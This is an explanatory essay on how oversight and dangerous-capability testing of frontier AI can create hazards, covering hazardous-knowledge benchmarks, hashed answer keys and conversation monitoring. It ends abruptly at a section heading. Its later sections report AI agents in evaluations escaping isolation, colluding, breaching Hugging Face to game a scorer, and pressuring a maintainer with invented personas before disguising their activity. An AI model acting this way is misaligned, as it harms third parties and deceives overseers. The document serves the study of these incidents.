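# Can oversight of frontier AI models avoid creating the hazards it monitors for?

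## What oversight of frontier models collects and how it can add to risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The companies that build them, government institutes and outside researchers all oversee them, before and after release. Most of this work endangers nobody. A test of arithmetic, for example, produces only sums and a score. Oversight of severe misuse is harder to do safely, because the methods it uses can each create a new danger. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, overseers write questions about dangerous subjects, run the model with its protections weakened, or read what members of the public type into it.

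### Three activities and the material they leave

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities drawn up after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The tests it proposes include ones for knowledge useful in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, skill at psychological manipulation, and the ability to do AI research or to act without human direction. Developers run such evaluations on their own models because regulations and their own commitments require them to assess risks, and because decisions about release depend on the results.

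Governments also test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. AISI belongs to a ten-member network of government evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

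A model may refuse a question that it can answer, so testers often work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version whose refusals or misuse filters somebody has weakened for the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute switches off the developers' filters and allows access to the open internet in cyber tests to measure the most that a model can do. The tests leave behind a weakened model that someone has to guard, as well as transcripts that may contain a working attack or a good laboratory plan, and the prompts and tools that produced them. Song and colleagues think a company or country may want to warn others when it finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. They add that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

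A hazardous-knowledge test set is a set of questions used to measure how much a model knows that could help someone cause mass harm. One public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), WMDP covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and researchers have also used it to check methods for removing such knowledge from a model. Companies add their own questions. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which is based on Meta's framework for frontier AI, assessors combined public tests, including WMDP, with private ones about workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberately chosen stand-ins for them.

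An evaluation often includes a test set, which needs separate attention because anyone who gets a copy can keep it long after the tested model has gone out of use. If the copy includes the answer key, the reader also learns which answers are right.

Conversation monitoring is automated and human review of what users and a model write to each other. The model's provider usually does the monitoring, since the conversations pass through its computers. Song and colleagues describe two purposes: finding users who are trying to misuse the system, and learning how people in general use it and what risks follow. The resulting records include stored conversations, lists of flagged accounts, reviewers' notes and, occasionally, referrals, in which the company reports a user to the police without being ordered to. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so these records are sensitive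 even when none of the users is dangerous.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

One design principle of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, is to measure capabilities useful for causing biological harm "while minimizing information hazards". The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information because everyone already accepts that it can hurt people.

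Some of these hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Others come from a general idea alone. A capable physicist who hears that fission can power a bomb may work out the rest, and proof that somebody has built one is helpful in itself. An evaluation can produce both kinds. A transcript containing a complete attack is dangerous data, and announcing only that a model has found a new route to some harm still passes on an idea.

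An attention hazard is the risk created when publicity points people to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public knowledge. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so a malicious person has to search widely for the most potent ones, and anyone who singles them out shortens the search. Defenders' conclusions therefore become more useful to an attacker as defenders get better at identifying the worst vulnerabilities.

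Suppose a virologist writes fifty test questions, taking every answer from a published paper. The virologist has read several thousand papers and picked out the fifty findings that matter most for causing harm, and someone who steals the file gets that selection without doing the reading. Using only public answers is therefore only a partial defence of a test set, because it avoids revealing new facts but does not reduce the attention hazard.

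Bostrom's typology does not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so it is much more useful for noticing a risk than for judging its size. He also thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

### How oversight adds to risk

Oversight can add to risk by writing down or gathering dangerous information, by causing harm directly during a test, or by giving companies or states power over users.

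Writing down dangerous information can put it within reach of people who would misuse it, a risk Bostrom illustrates with military research. A country develops a weapon to protect itself, spies or leaks carry the design abroad, and in the next war its soldiers face a weapon their own side invented. Test questions written for defensive purposes can likewise be stolen and misused. Gathering existing information can also do harm, even when nothing new is invented, as with the virologist's fifty questions or a folder of every prompt that has ever defeated a model's safeguards.

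A test can also cause harm directly, even if nobody learns anything from it. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a case OpenAI disclosed the same month, in which models under evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Deleting the test questions afterwards would not have reduced the harm in either case.

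Collecting users' data gives whoever holds it power over them, even when the system works as intended. Bostrom uses the term "information infrastructure misuse hazard" for the risk that a system serves a harmful purpose by working exactly as specified. He had in mind government databases and firms such as Google that hold personal information on hundreds of millions of people. He argued that even if the people who build such a system are trustworthy, a later government that inherits it may not be. He asks the reader to imagine a modern Stalin whose security service could search everyone's old emails and search queries, including those written unguardedly before he came to power. The concern applies at least as well to chatbot conversations as to search queries, because people explain themselves to chatbots at length.

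A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent another. For example, encrypting a question file does not restrain an agent with internet access, and running a test offline does not protect a user whose private conversation a reviewer has misread.

### How much is added, and who holds it

Added hazard is the risk that an oversight activity creates beyond what would exist without it. CSIS proposes judging models by a similar standard, the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. Every oversight design should likewise be judged by how much risk it adds, compared with both what is already available and having no oversight, and by who ends up holding the sensitive material.

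How much a leaked document helps someone depends on what they already have. CSIS compares each actor's position to a ladder with some rungs in place (money, training, equipment, materials) and others missing. A leaked answer key gives almost nothing to a state laboratory with its own virologists. It could matter a good deal to a trained biologist who lacks one step, while a novice might not be able to use it at all. A feasible written plan also doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that a leaked document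 may be less dangerous than its contents imply, at least in biology, where the reader still needs materials and laboratory skills. This is less reassuring for cyber tests, where the leaked text may itself be usable as a weapon.

Conversation monitoring has a different baseline, because the provider already has to process the conversations for the model to reply. Monitoring adds human readers, perhaps longer storage, and labels. The labels matter most because they can turn an archive of a billion unsorted chats, which is hard to abuse by hand, into a list of 5,000 users whom a classifier has marked as suspicious, which is easy to hand over, steal or demand.

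Having no oversight also has risks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October. While the pause lasted, it removed the danger from those tests, but also the knowledge they would have produced. An activity that adds some hazard can still be well worth doing if it prevents more than it adds. However, nobody has a good way to measure both on one scale, so in practice overseers compare them by judgement.

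The risk a file poses depends on who holds it. If fifty questions are stored on an offline computer in a government laboratory, only the laboratory's staff and anyone who can break in can read them. Once the author posts them on a public website, everybody can read them and nobody can take them back.

### Why secrecy alone is no answer

Overseers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Some answers are hazardous, and a developer who knows a test's questions can train a model to pass it, which is why Song and colleagues want evaluators to keep their resources secure. But a check that outsiders can't inspect may be wrong, and its owners may abuse it.

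These tests are easy to get wrong, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists several ways it can happen. A model may score well because its training data contained something close to the test items. High scores on a written test may not predict success in a real laboratory. Some benchmarks built on genetic sequences may overstate a model's ability, because simple features such as sequence length are enough to solve their tasks. An outside scientist who can examine the questions might find such a fault. If no outsider can examine them, a government could hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one and never discover the mistake.

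Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power, so they naturally come to see publication as a threat to national security. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide information may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

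Outside scrutiny of oversight can shrink quickly, as it has in the United States. The federal body that assesses new models is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that officials there, who are supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it to the public. Outsiders would have a hard time finding out if the center had misjudged a model,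 though none of this proves that it has.

CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, but not instructions that would enable misuse. Song and colleagues go further and describe an ideal in which the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. Cryptographic tools might help achieve this.

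### What fairness audits have in common with this, and where they differ

People who check automated decisions for discrimination have faced a similar difficulty for years. A fairness audit checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, for instance whether a bank's lending software turns down more women than men. To do this, the auditor needs data on people's race, sex or health. Deleting that data leaves the software able to discriminate through details that stand in for it, such as a postcode, and prevents the auditor from detecting the problem. But collecting the data can also harm the people the audit is meant to protect. The data may leak, an employee may use it to discriminate on purpose, or a later government may demand it.

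The statistic that such an auditor wants is often simple. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision:

gap = (share of group A with a favourable decision) − (share of group B with a favourable decision)

Suppose 1,000 people from group A apply for a loan and the bank approves 600 of them, or 60%. Another 400 people apply from group B, and the bank approves 180, or 45%. The gap of 15 percentage points shows an auditor where to look, though it cannot establish whether the bank discriminated, since the groups may differ in income or debts. The auditor can publish the gap without naming any applicants. Each applicant also has very little effect on it. If the bank reversed one refusal in group B, the approval rate there would rise to 45.25% and the gap would shrink to 14.75 points.

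That last property makes fairness audits a promising source of methods, but it is also where the comparison with misuse monitoring weakens. A fairness audit measures averages over many people, so a technique that blurs or hides each person's data can still leave the result nearly unchanged. Misuse monitoring has to find rare individuals. If twenty of a service's ten million users are planning an attack, an accurate estimate that two users in a million are dangerous would be of some use to a policymaker but would not help someone trying to stop those twenty. Finding them means checking every user, and a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless user in a hundred would flag about 100,000 harmless people. Song and colleagues therefore name a low false positive rate as a goal for research on monitoring users.

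Tests of a model's knowledge are more like the fairness audit. A regulator usually needs a score over many questions, and the sensitive part is the individual questions, so it is possible, at least in principle, to report the score while protecting the questions.

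## Writing a test of dangerous knowledge without publishing that knowledge

An evaluator can report a model's score without showing anyone the questions, but someone still has to write them. If the questions contain real weapons knowledge, the file is hazardous as soon as it exists. A test writer can keep real hazardous questions private, publish proxy questions about related but less dangerous knowledge, or publish the questions and withhold the answers.

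### Keeping real questions private

Private test questions can measure a model's dangerous knowledge most directly. A company can ask its model about a difficult step in making a weapon, since only its own staff and contractors will read the question and the reply. The added hazard then depends mostly on how well the company secures the questions and replies.

When details of a test are kept secret, outsiders can't tell what a score means. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. In one example, a trial about acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic compared the scores of people using its model Claude Opus 4 with a baseline of 25% for people who had only the internet. It treated a fivefold rise as a sign of significant additional risk, but five times 25% is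 125%, which nobody can reach if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't work out what the threshold meant. Ho and Berg accept that some of this secrecy guards against information hazards, but publishing the range of a scale is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

Private tests also make it hard to compare companies. When Ho and Berg wrote, outsiders could not know how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial. Companies have a reason to test too little or to underreport, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Results from independent testers may therefore deserve more trust, though those testers often don't get the newest models before release. Protected hardware might eventually let them run private questions without showing the questions to the developer.

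### Proxy questions in the WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) also objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that each private test covers only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score leaves the others unexamined, and that researchers elsewhere can't use the questions to develop defences. In response, they created WMDP, the public test of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Meta's assessors later used. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000.

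WMDP sorts knowledge into three colour-coded levels. Green is general knowledge that a model ought to keep, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Red is directly dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and the skills people need before they can search for software vulnerabilities. All of WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge, and a model's score is meant to indicate how much red knowledge it has.

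The writers looked for yellow questions among the precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose a restaurant wants to know whether a rival's cook could reproduce its secret sauce, without giving away the recipe. It could ask about a technique the cook would have to learn first (a precursor), a similar sauce already in cookbooks (a neighbour), or one of the ingredients (a component). A component question gives away the most, because it concerns a real part of the recipe. In WMDP, the component questions are mainly about cyberweapons, which combine several parts. The writers chose parts with mostly offensive uses because researchers also use WMDP to test ways of erasing knowledge from models, and erasing defensive knowledge would hurt the people who protect networks.

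At least two experts from different organisations then reviewed every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the test against US export-control rules, which restrict the release of some technical information as well as the sale of weapons.

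This is a careful procedure, but it has two weaknesses. The experts flagged questions according to their own views of what is risky, so two reviewers could disagree about which to flag. They also judged one question at a time, which can't reveal the attention hazard of the whole collection. Li and colleagues reduced that hazard by leaving out some areas of biology. They argue that most of the more specialised biology they kept is knowledge an unskilled person could readily find online.

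### The check against 122 removed questions

A proxy is useful only if it tracks the knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues tested the public questions against a private set of 122 biology questions that the experts had removed as sensitive. They ran this test on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning, which is training meant to erase a subject from a model.

Their unlearning method scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text, while leaving the signals for ordinary text nearly unchanged. They trained the model on research papers rather than on the test questions. Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. It scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The larger Yi-34B fell further on the public questions,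 from 75.3% to 30.7%.

The result supports the proxy, since erasing yellow knowledge also erased knowledge that the experts had thought too sensitive to publish, but the evidence is thin. With only 122 questions, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the two sets could differ noticeably in difficulty without the check detecting it. The similar scores after unlearning are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has lost the subject will score near 25% on almost any four-option test.

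Testing two versions of one small model also can't show that the proxy works for frontier models. A much stronger model might know far more of the red material than its yellow score suggests. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the public questions while leaving its more dangerous knowledge intact, which would make the public score falsely reassuring. The check covered only biology, so it doesn't show how well the proxy works for chemical or cyber weapons.

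A multiple-choice test only requires a model to choose the right answer from four options, which is easier than producing it unprompted and much easier than combining many answers into a plan that works. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. A model may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. The test also doesn't show whether a model would give dangerous help to someone who asked for it.

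Writing the public test also produced a private file of 122 sensitive questions, about one for every ten biology questions now in WMDP. The file made the check possible, but someone has to guard it.

### Two question counts and a restricted reading list

The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which maintains the test, cut it to 3,668 on 23 April 2024, so accounts of the test give different totals. According to the project's notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, CAIS removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long to run conveniently, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The current set has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

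People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped identify the weak questions. Another outsider, Timothée Chauvin, found a fault in how the cybersecurity test shuffled its answer options, and CAIS fixed it within days of publishing the paper. A private test would have had fewer readers to catch such mistakes.

WMDP also came with collections of text for unlearning experiments. The biology collection consists of papers from PubMed, a public database of medical research, including those the question writers had used. An earlier copy of the notes at Ecosyste.ms shows that researchers could download the other collections directly but had to request this one. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write WMDP, ran the request form. Applicants had to give their names, institutions and collaborators, and promise not to pass the files to anyone else without permission.

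Anyone can read these papers, so the restriction was probably a response to the attention hazard. Like the virologist's fifty questions, the collection saves a reader the work of searching. The application process was a low barrier, since SecureBio told applicants to get in touch if the files hadn't arrived within 24 hours, but it left a record of who had a copy.

The later notes list the biology collection with the others on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page there shows about 24,500 entries, last updated in May 2025. Hugging Face lets owners require approval before a download, so CAIS may have kept the restriction after the move.

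### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. Laboratory work also depends on know-how that rarely gets into papers, such as how to tell from a picture of cells why an experiment failed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests this kind of troubleshooting.

SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate research experience and averaged nearly six. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text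 only.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. By the time SecureBio finished measuring this, the public had been using such models for a year.

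The experts could have a low average without getting most of their laboratory work wrong, because each answer represents what a few virologists agreed on and an individual may have a different but workable approach. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents. It also found several cases in which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, which raises the question of who should mark the test once models can answer more accurately than the people who wrote it.

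VCT consists partly of neighbour questions. It covers virology methods that someone could misuse and closely related ones. All of them are standard techniques in beneficial research. SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous, as well as general methods of molecular and cell biology.

Publishing VCT's answers would be riskier than publishing WMDP's, because SecureBio deliberately chose problems whose answers are hard to find online. A complete answer key would put in writing the advice that someone would otherwise need to get from an experienced colleague. The announcement sets no rules for who may obtain the questions, but companies other than SecureBio use the test, including Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam.

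Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. Experts average 21.1% on the text-only part. Scores on this version aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the original 322 questions, particularly if a company runs only the text part. The o3 result dates from 2025, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

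### How public tests wear out

A test saturates when most new models score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish them. When Ho and Berg reviewed the field in June 2025, automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were VCT and parts of WMDP and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Models were already close to the top on WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not on VCT. On most public biology tests, models had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many of these tests as "pretty much saturated".

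A proxy test is most useful for screening models, and saturation removes that use. Ho and Berg regard a low score as good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because real work involves equipment, materials and physical skill that the questions leave out. Li and colleagues had suggested using a WMDP score above some threshold to select models for closer testing by experts, but the threshold no longer helps with that choice if every new frontier model passes it.

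Harder questions tend to be more hazardous, because they either come closer to red knowledge or record know-how that nobody had written down. Making a question artificially difficult can avoid this, but it may make the test less realistic. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, tests whether models can find mistakes inserted into public laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider VCT much more informative about risk than either of the other two, and its answers would also reveal the most.

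Some researchers have published more dangerous questions anyway. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) criticise WMDP for testing recall of facts rather than realistic misuse, and they released 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines. Language models generated the questions from sources that included official lists of controlled substances, focusing on the technical obstacles that someone attempting misuse would face. Before a reply is marked, a model writes a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer would contain. The questions don't include answers, and a capable model could produce many of the questions on request. But an attacker could use a list of the main obstacles to decide where to direct effort, and each run of the test also creates hazardous checklists.

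### Whether a public test could help restore dangerous knowledge

The WMDP questions are not very good training material for a dangerous model, though some people worry that a public test set could be used that way. The questions amount to a few thousand short facts, mostly available elsewhere, and a model trained on them would mainly learn to pass WMDP.

The questions in a public test would be more useful for measuring progress. Someone trying to restore erased knowledge to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, needs to know whether each attempt has worked. A public test with an answer key lets them score each attempt quickly without an expert. Defenders need the same measurement, because without it they can't tell which methods of erasing knowledge last.

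The accompanying text is a greater concern than the questions. Li and colleagues erased cybersecurity knowledge from an open model, Mistral-7B, using an early version of their method. When they then trained it on text from their own cybersecurity collections, its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledge that their method therefore can't protect an open-weight model from someone who retrains it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers, however, can erase the knowledge again after any customer retrains the model and before anyone uses the result.

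This makes the original restriction on the biology text look sensible, though its benefit was limited because anyone with time and some knowledge of the field could assemble a similar collection from PubMed. On this evidence, the WMDP questions themselves add little hazard, and a ready-made collection of relevant papers adds somewhat more.

### Public questions with hidden answers

Publishing the questions without a readable answer key seems to offer the benefits of openness at a lower risk. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed doing this with a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody has a practical way to run the calculation backwards. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. Bricman's procedure for a test works as follows:

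1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, and hashes each answer together with its question.
2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, then sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or for which their hashes don't match.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, alongside the hashed answers.

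A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches. The auditor never sees a readable answer, so nobody holds the complete answer key. This is an advantage over a private test, where a single theft could reveal everything.

An attacker can still recover a hashed answer by guessing. If the question is "In which capital city did the society hold its first meeting?", there are only about 200 possible answers, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Hashing each answer together with its question prevents an attacker from reusing one table of hashes across questions, but the attacker can still hash every capital city together with this question.

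Bricman's main defence is to make each hash slow to compute. The time needed for an attack is then

time = (number of guesses × time per hash) ÷ number of processor cores

Bricman gives settings that allow about one hash per minute on one core of an ordinary computer. Hashing all 200 capitals would take at most 3 hours and 20 minutes. Four-option questions are easier still to crack. Hashing every option of all 3,668 WMDP questions would take about ten days on one core, so hashing would be pointless for a test in that format. Hashing a million possible answers to one question would take almost two years on one core, but only 17 hours on a thousand cores.

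Hashing therefore hides only answers that are hard to guess. The wording also has to match exactly, because "Washington" and "Washington, D.C." produce completely different hashes. Bricman suggests asking for things like the standard name of a chemical. Requiring an exact match rules out most of what makes VCT informative, since advice on rescuing a failed experiment has many acceptable wordings.

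Better models make the guessing problem worse. An attacker could ask a model for its 50 most likely answers and hash those first, which would take less than an hour on one core. Bricman replies that a model able to put the right answer in its top 50 already has some of the knowledge, and that an attacker may have easier ways to get the rest. This is partly true, but the attacker still wouldn't know which of the 50 answers is correct. Checking them against the published hash would identify it, which might otherwise take an expert or an experiment. The protection has probably weakened since 2023, because the models available for guessing are much better now.

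Reporting only the number of right answers wouldn't solve this either. An attacker could submit a full set of answers, change one and submit again. If the total fell, the original answer was correct. Hashing makes it harder to use the test for training a dangerous model, because each check is slow and an almost-correct answer gets no credit. But it can't stop a developer from lying about the score, or a model from deliberately giving wrong answers. Bricman hoped that cryptographic proofs might one day deal with false reports by developers.

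The questions remain readable, so the attention hazard remains. Bricman cites a 2004 report on al-Qaeda's files, according to which the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Visibly hiding the answers may make them more attractive, as the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did for the book. One of Bricman's suggestions is to mix in many harmless questions so that attackers waste effort on the wrong ones, but this makes the score less informative. If only 10 questions out of 100 are dangerous, a model could score 90% without knowing any of the dangerous answers, or 10% while knowing all of them.

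## Running a dangerous-capability evaluation without causing harm

Written questions can show what a model knows, but not whether it can carry out an attack. To test that, evaluators give the model tools and a target and let it work, sometimes for more than a day. The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. Evaluators must keep the attack inside the simulation and also keep the questions safe.

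### Why evaluators weaken safeguards and add realism

Evaluators weaken a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, because those safeguards can fail in real use. A criminal might get around them, or steal the model and run it without them. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates a model's maximum cyber ability by testing the model without the automated filters (classifiers) that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk activity.

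Evaluators need realistic test conditions. A human attacker can look things up and download software, so a model that has to work offline may do worse in a test than it would for a criminal. Evaluators also need very hard tasks, because the best models get near-perfect scores on easy ones.

Each of these choices removes something that would limit the damage. Without filters, nothing blocks a harmful step, and with internet access that step can reach a real computer. A model that can't solve its task by the intended route may look for another. Because the evaluator has told the model to attack something, safety also depends on the model distinguishing its permitted target from everyone else, which several models failed to do in July 2026.

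### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. Within days, agents had reached the internet, found one another and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

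*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they couldn't solve.

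OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

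The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. It had missed earlier signs from training in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were.

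OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not run them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The outside review also has limits. Two of the researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark in the text. They did not examine the earlier training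 incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies, so their review supports the account of what happened at Hugging Face but does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

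In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches.

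AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. A member of the public who suspected some of the code was malicious had opened it in an isolated environment. The maintainer had read the proposed change carefully, and a busier one might have accepted it.

AISI has published the number of runs for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that went wrong. Together they give these rates:

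| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The samples are small, so even if every run had been independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and less than 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's single bad run also used something that another company's agent had left in public. The ten bad runs may therefore reflect fewer than ten separate decisions to go out of bounds.

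The rates don't apply to ordinary use either. Few customers ask a model to break into a network, and those who do face filters that AISI had switched off. A run also involves many steps of unsupervised work, so a rate of one in five runs isn't comparable to one in five conversations. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production.

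AISI named four contributing causes. The agents pursued their goal persistently. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The agents had open internet access, with no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Finally, nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, although OpenAI notes that the prompt did list which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

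The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Of the four causes, this one seems the easiest for other evaluators to repeat, because a test procedure that has been safe for years can become dangerous without anyone changing it.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

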